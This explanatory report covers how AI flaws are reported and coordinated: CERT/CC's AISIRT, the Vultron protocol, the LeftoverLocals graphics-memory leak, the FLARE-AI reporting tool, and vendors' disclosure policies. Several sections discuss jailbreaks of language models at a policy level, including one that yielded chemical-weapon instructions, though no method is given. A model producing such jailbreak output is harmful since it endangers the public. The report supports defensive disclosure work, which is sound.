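NIST's plans partly support the lesson. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides, proposes two lines of work. One would update existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI, much as McIlvenny and Touhill recommended. The other would produce separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety. The investigators at the gate would not know at first which set of guidance applied to their missing truck.

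### Are the tools still lacking?

For the code around AI models, this lesson is out of date. AI now finds so many possible bugs that people struggle to deal with them all. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that commercial and open-source developers were having trouble keeping up with a flood of reports, many produced with advanced AI models and some completely wrong. At a forum that July, attended mostly by people who receive such reports or assign CVE IDs, participants said their workloads had risen sharply, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The number of published CVEs was already growing, reaching more than 48,000 in 2025, up 38% from 2023, according to Trend Micro, a security company that has built an AI system to look for flaws in AI infrastructure.

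Tools for spotting known vulnerabilities have more gaps. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* checked whether commercial scanners covered vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited in ten AI products. Coverage was complete for Ollama and Langflow, but below half for six of the ten, including 22% for Hugging Face. The percentages are based on three to six vulnerabilities per product, so the ranking means little. Even so, a customer who relies on a scanner might expect it to catch nearly all vulnerabilities under active attack.

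Neither kind of tool would help the base with the missing truck much. A scanner looks for known vulnerable products and a bug-finder looks for mistakes in code, but a poisoned model can run on code without mistakes. McIlvenny and Touhill's complaint still seems to hold for weaknesses in the model itself.

### How much of the team has had to change?

McIlvenny estimated in 2024 that "at least 20%" of the structure she was presenting would need to evolve. She did not say which parts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's account, and "at least" sets no upper limit. The figure is best read as an admission that the design was provisional.

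The way the team receives reports has changed little. It shared CERT/CC's reporting form from the beginning, and in 2026 experts from AISIRT and CERT/CC both review the AI reports that arrive in VINCE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The range of problems the team handles may have widened, which would be a substantial change for a team built around security. In 2024 McIlvenny spoke of vulnerabilities, but a post she wrote with Sarvepalli, listed in the Software Engineering Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*, is about the team's role in coordinating "flaws and vulnerabilities".

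McIlvenny and Touhill were early, but their plan to make AISIRT a hub for best practice now has more competition. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, introduced its own approach to AI incidents in *Defending AI Systems* (2025), which considers agents that range from assistants to systems with no human supervision. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, joined NIST and others in publishing advice on preparing for and managing incidents that involve what they call "super intelligence". NIST's slides list Carnegie Mellon's work on documenting incidents among several existing resources, including a Japanese guide.

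### What they have argued since

In October 2024 McIlvenny, Touhill and four SEI colleagues wrote a white paper on "counter AI", meaning action to defeat AI systems, and on what can be done about it, according to a Software Engineering Institute list. In March 2025, on the podcast All Quiet on the Second Front, Touhill discussed how AI affects cybersecurity and what leaders should do about it (*Greg Touhill, Director of the SEI’s CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University*, 2025). The episode notes directed listeners to AISIRT. His 2023 interview is a better guide to his reasoning. In it he described AISIRT as a kind of "A.I. Cyber Watch" that would solve issues before they became problems. That is more ambitious than responding to incidents, and it fits his earlier view that the CERT Division should prevent trouble as well as react to it.

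The Software Engineering Institute's *SEI Defines Framework for National Security Cyber Research* (2026), published that September, starts from a similar concern. It warns that hostile states have gained footholds in critical infrastructure and that new AI tools are adding to the pressure. The SEI issued it in the institute's name, so it is weak evidence of what Touhill or McIlvenny personally thinks.

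McIlvenny's position has become more specific. The description of her September 2024 podcast, the Software Engineering Institute's *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* (2024), covered only the same three kinds of threat as the RSA talk. By 2026 she was more concerned with problems that never reach a team like hers. She told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws had probably gone unreported, and that people who do report one often tell only one vendor and don't check whether other products share the weakness. Nobody can count unreported flaws, but vendors' policies make her suspicion plausible. Of the AI vendors examined in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, 44% did not mention AI problems in their policies, and another 39% dismissed such reports or had no way of receiving them.

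She also told Carnegie Mellon University that AI researchers should learn from security specialists and then adapt the methods that don't suit AI. This leaves more room for disagreement than "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" does. She compares the present stage to the early days of industrial control systems and cloud computing, which also started outside mainstream security and later joined it. The comparison is encouraging for flaws such as a graphics processor that leaks data, where a vendor can change the code. It is less helpful for a model that misreads a sticker, because the engineers who secured control systems could usually describe a repaired system, which is harder to do for such a model.

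## How Householder, Sarvepalli and McIlvenny would have AI flaws reported and fixed

A flaw in one AI component can affect products from a dozen companies. They all need to hear about it, check their products and prepare a fix, ideally before attackers find out. Householder's most detailed proposal for organising this is Vultron, a protocol he designed for software in general. His later work with Sarvepalli and McIlvenny is about bringing AI into the same kind of coordination.

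### How Vultron tracks a case

In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) describes a process that begins when one person learns of a vulnerability. From then on, everyone who knows about it has to keep asking what they should do and who else needs to be told. The case ends when they have nothing more to do and nobody else to tell. He treats a case with one vendor as a simple version of a case with many, because shared components are now so common in software that CERT/CC often has to coordinate several vendors at once.

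Vultron gives every participant three state machines, each a list of the conditions something can be in and the rules for moving between them.

One state machine tracks how a participant handles the report. The participant receives it, decides whether it is valid, accepts it for work or defers it, and eventually closes it. Each participant does this separately, so one vendor may be writing a patch while another still doubts that the problem exists.

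Another tracks the embargo, an agreement to keep the vulnerability quiet for a time. One participant proposes an embargo, and the others can accept it or suggest different terms. They can later revise it or end it early, and participants are free to leave. Householder admits that managing an embargo does not ensure that everyone publishes at the same time, and he left that problem for future work.

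The last one records six facts about the case:

| Letter | What has happened | Tracked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V | The vendor knows about the vulnerability | Each vendor |
| F | A fix is ready | Each vendor |
| D | The fix has reached the affected systems | Each participant that deploys it |
| P | The public knows | The whole case |
| X | A working exploit is public | The whole case |
| A | Someone has seen attacks | The whole case |

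A lowercase letter means "not yet", so a new case is *vfdpxa*. A vendor can't have a fix ready before it knows about the vulnerability, and nobody can deploy a fix that isn't ready, so the first three letters have only four possible combinations. The other three can each be lowercase or uppercase, which gives eight combinations and 4 × 8 = 32 possible states. The order of events also matters. A case that passes through *VFDpxa* has gone well, because systems were fixed before the public or any attacker knew. In *vfdPXA*, attacks are under way and the vendor is only beginning to find out.

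Vultron is meant to let different organisations' software exchange information about a case and interpret it the same way. It was still at version 0.4.0 in the 2022 report, and Householder did not promise that the early versions after it would be compatible. Vultron also can't make anyone cooperate, and a vendor that ignores a report remains at the first step.

### A leak in graphics processors

The process worked for LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that matters to AI. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits announced it in January 2024. Graphics processors do most of the computing for AI models, and some did not clear a fast local memory after a program had used it, so another program on the same machine could read what was left. The researchers used the leak to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user.

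They had reported the problem to CERT/CC the previous September, and the coordination included all the major makers of graphics processors. Chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination were affected. When the researchers published, Apple had fixed its newest chips but not all its older ones, Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and AMD was still preparing its mitigations. In Vultron's terms, the case had a single *P* but different values of *F* and *D* for different vendors, so a list of affected companies with one date for "fixed" would have been misleading.

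The case was easy to define, though hard to coordinate. A chip maker can confirm that a fix works by checking that the memory no longer holds another program's data.

### When is a trained model fixed?

There is rarely such a clear test for a trained model. If a prompt produced a forbidden answer six times in ten before an update and does so once in a hundred after it, the vendor has made real progress. Whether that counts as *F* depends on the harm the answer could do, since one failure in a hundred may be acceptable for a wrong date but not for instructions for making a weapon. Vultron allows only *f* or *F*, so the participants would have to agree in advance on what justifies changing one to the other.

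CSET recommended that disclosures about machine learning emphasise mitigations, which reduce the danger, over patches. This is sensible advice for vulnerabilities with no complete fix, but it makes it harder to decide when an embargo should end, because there may be no patch release date to tie it to and a vendor can keep improving a mitigation indefinitely.

Companies and researchers disagree about how much can be done to fix jailbreaks. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. (Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of the leading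 developers.) Both could be right. Stopping the method in a particular report may take days, while making a model that nobody can jailbreak may take years or never happen. Coordinated disclosure only needs the first, just as security teams can close a case about one bug while the program still has others.

Deployment is different too. A vendor that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everybody at once, so *F* and *D* may come within minutes of each other. But if people have downloaded the model and trained their own versions of it, *D* may never be complete.

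### Lessons from the first AI cases

In 2024 Householder, Sarvepalli, McIlvenny and six SEI colleagues published *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*, about AI cases that CERT/CC had coordinated. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that coordinators had begun to handle AI vulnerabilities in their existing process, but that ways of reporting AI flaws remained fragmented and inconsistent. McIlvenny and Gregory Strom, an SEI software engineer, co-wrote *FLARE-AI*, so this is partly the SEI's own account of its work.

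The 2024 report lists Sarvepalli second among its nine authors. Householder also thanked Sarvepalli and three others for conversations that helped him sort through the ideas behind Vultron. These credits show that Sarvepalli has been involved in the general argument as well as in individual cases, but not which ideas were his.

### A proposal for a coordination centre

McIlvenny spoke at a 2024 workshop on how outsiders should evaluate AI systems and co-wrote the resulting paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with 33 others. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its case in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: independent researchers find flaws that companies miss but, as McIlvenny also complains, often tell nobody or only one developer. Telling only one is dangerous because an attack on one model often works on others.

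The first of the paper's three proposals is a standard report that gives the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and which policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the reporter should also measure how often relevant prompts lead to the bad output. The vendor could repeat that measurement after an update to help decide whether the model is fixed.

The second proposal is for companies, whose terms of service often forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection. These terms can deter honest research. The paper recommends that companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, and that they pay for reports of safety and trustworthiness problems as well as security ones.

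The third is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone who might need to act, from training data suppliers to app makers, and tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

CERT/CC already does much of this for software, and Vultron's embargo rules cover the same negotiations. But the new centre would have a much wider scope, because it would handle flaws that break no security policy. McIlvenny's name on the paper suggests that she accepts the need for such a body. Because the paper has 34 authors, her name is not good evidence that she wants CERT/CC to be that body or to take reports of bias.

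### From a form to a vulnerability note

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a working version of the standard report and of some of the routing. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, two of them from CERT/CC. The systems had little in common. The form for MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug bounty form had seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients said that to decide what was urgent, they needed to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms included that question.

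A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the site stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The software then produces a file that other programs can read and suggests recipients. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from the list. FLARE-AI does not store the report by default.

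In the paper's sample report, someone used features of OpenAI's programming interface to recover part of several models' internal numbers. The reporter rates the flaw as severe but uncommon and intends to publish within 30 days. They also tick the box for harm that has already happened, although the report says they found the flaw by testing, so someone still has to check the answers on a standardised form.

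If the reporter chooses CERT/CC, the report goes to VINCE through a connection that Strom built. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and AISIRT then review the report and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. CERT/CC can then issue a CVE ID and publish a vulnerability note.

McIlvenny says that the connection will allow "cross-platform examination". In the sample case, that would mean checking whether other companies' interfaces reveal the same information, which is probably the most useful thing CERT/CC could do. A CVE ID would help less, because OpenAI's customers have nothing to install. The ID would matter much more if the flaw were in a library that thousands of developers had downloaded.

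FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but CERT/CC's own form is for vulnerabilities, so security problems go to coordinators such as CERT/CC and harms that have already occurred go to incident databases. The old disagreement about whether biased output is a vulnerability therefore matters less to the person filling in the form. It still matters to whoever is supposed to fix the bias, because an incident database can record a complaint but can't get a vendor to act.

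FLARE-AI is also at an early stage. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers had tried prototypes with real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes in the form, but nobody had yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave that for future work, along with flaws that spread when people adapt a shared model.

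The short form can also produce reports with too little detail. CERT/CC's own form has 13 required fields, more than twice as many as FLARE-AI's. People who receive reports told the designers that they wanted more detail, while people who file them wanted less. CERT/CC will have to ask reporters for any missing details, which it can't do if they were anonymous.

### Vendors who do not want the report

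Coordination also requires someone at the vendor to respond to reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* covers 264 companies, taken from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. It reports that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Companies that provide models did better than the rest, with 8% lacking a channel and about half mentioning AI. Among companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning, 68% had no channel. Many of these platforms are harder for an attacker to reach, which makes the gap somewhat less worrying.

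Vendors are much more likely to accept reports of problems that resemble ordinary security flaws. Policies treated model theft as in scope 90% of the time, manipulated inputs 80%, harmful output 45% and hallucinations 17%. Yet most of the real incidents the researchers examined involved content that AI systems produced. Two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI had a legal safe harbour, compared with 18% of those that didn't.

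A reporting channel does not guarantee a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that leading labs listen to Gleave's organisation but dispute the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent Elon Musk's AI company a report of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

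They also object to secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, even after the flaw is fixed. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Such an agreement could keep a case from reaching CERT/CC. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected vendors.

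Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so both have an interest in better terms. But the companies' published rules support much of what they say. Both men want labs to publish how they grade severity, and they want an independent body to receive reports, grade them and set a limited embargo. They would model this body on CERT/CC, and they call FLARE-AI a first step.

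CERT/CC could help when vendors don't answer reports, since a vendor may find a coordinator harder to ignore than one researcher. But a coordinator's main leverage over a slow vendor is that it will eventually publish the flaw. Publishing the details of a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon would endanger the public if the jailbreak still worked, and the vendor knows that. CERT/CC could still announce that the jailbreak exists and that the vendor hasn't fixed it. That would put some pressure on the vendor without giving attackers the method, though it might also prompt them to look for it.

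### More reports than people can check

FLARE-AI makes it easier to file reports at a time when the people who receive them are already overloaded. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. Obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but this did not always help, because a wrong report now often looked as professional as a right one, and staff had to try to reproduce the problem before they could dismiss it. They also received duplicate findings from people who had used similar tools.

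Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the forum that the growing number of CVE IDs was not a catastrophe, since only a small fraction of vulnerabilities need urgent action. This is more reassuring for companies deciding what to patch than for coordinators, who have to examine a report before they can tell whether it needs urgent action.

Duplicate reports of AI flaws could be harder to recognise. Researchers consulted about FLARE-AI warned that it might receive many reports of the same flaw with slightly different prompts or outputs. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports, because a search for identical text would miss these duplicates.

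AI also does some of the coordinators' work. Participants at the forum used it to draft CVE records, reproduce problems, translate messages and find the right person to contact. Householder had planned for automation in 2022. Vultron includes behaviour trees for tasks such as validating a report, notifying vendors and assigning a CVE ID. Behaviour trees, a technique from robotics, break a job into conditions to check and actions to take. Speakers at the forum still wanted people to check the AI's results, because models can misjudge a report without any sign of error.

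Processing reports faster does not give vendors more engineers to handle them. Daniel Larson of CISA said that organisations that assign CVE IDs when nobody else is responsible rely on vendors to confirm that a problem is real, and overloaded vendors may not do so before the disclosure date. AI tools also find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects, where there may be no vendor to ask. If the embargo ends first, the case is marked public (*P*) while the fix is still marked not ready (*f*), and users learn about a vulnerability that they can't yet fix.
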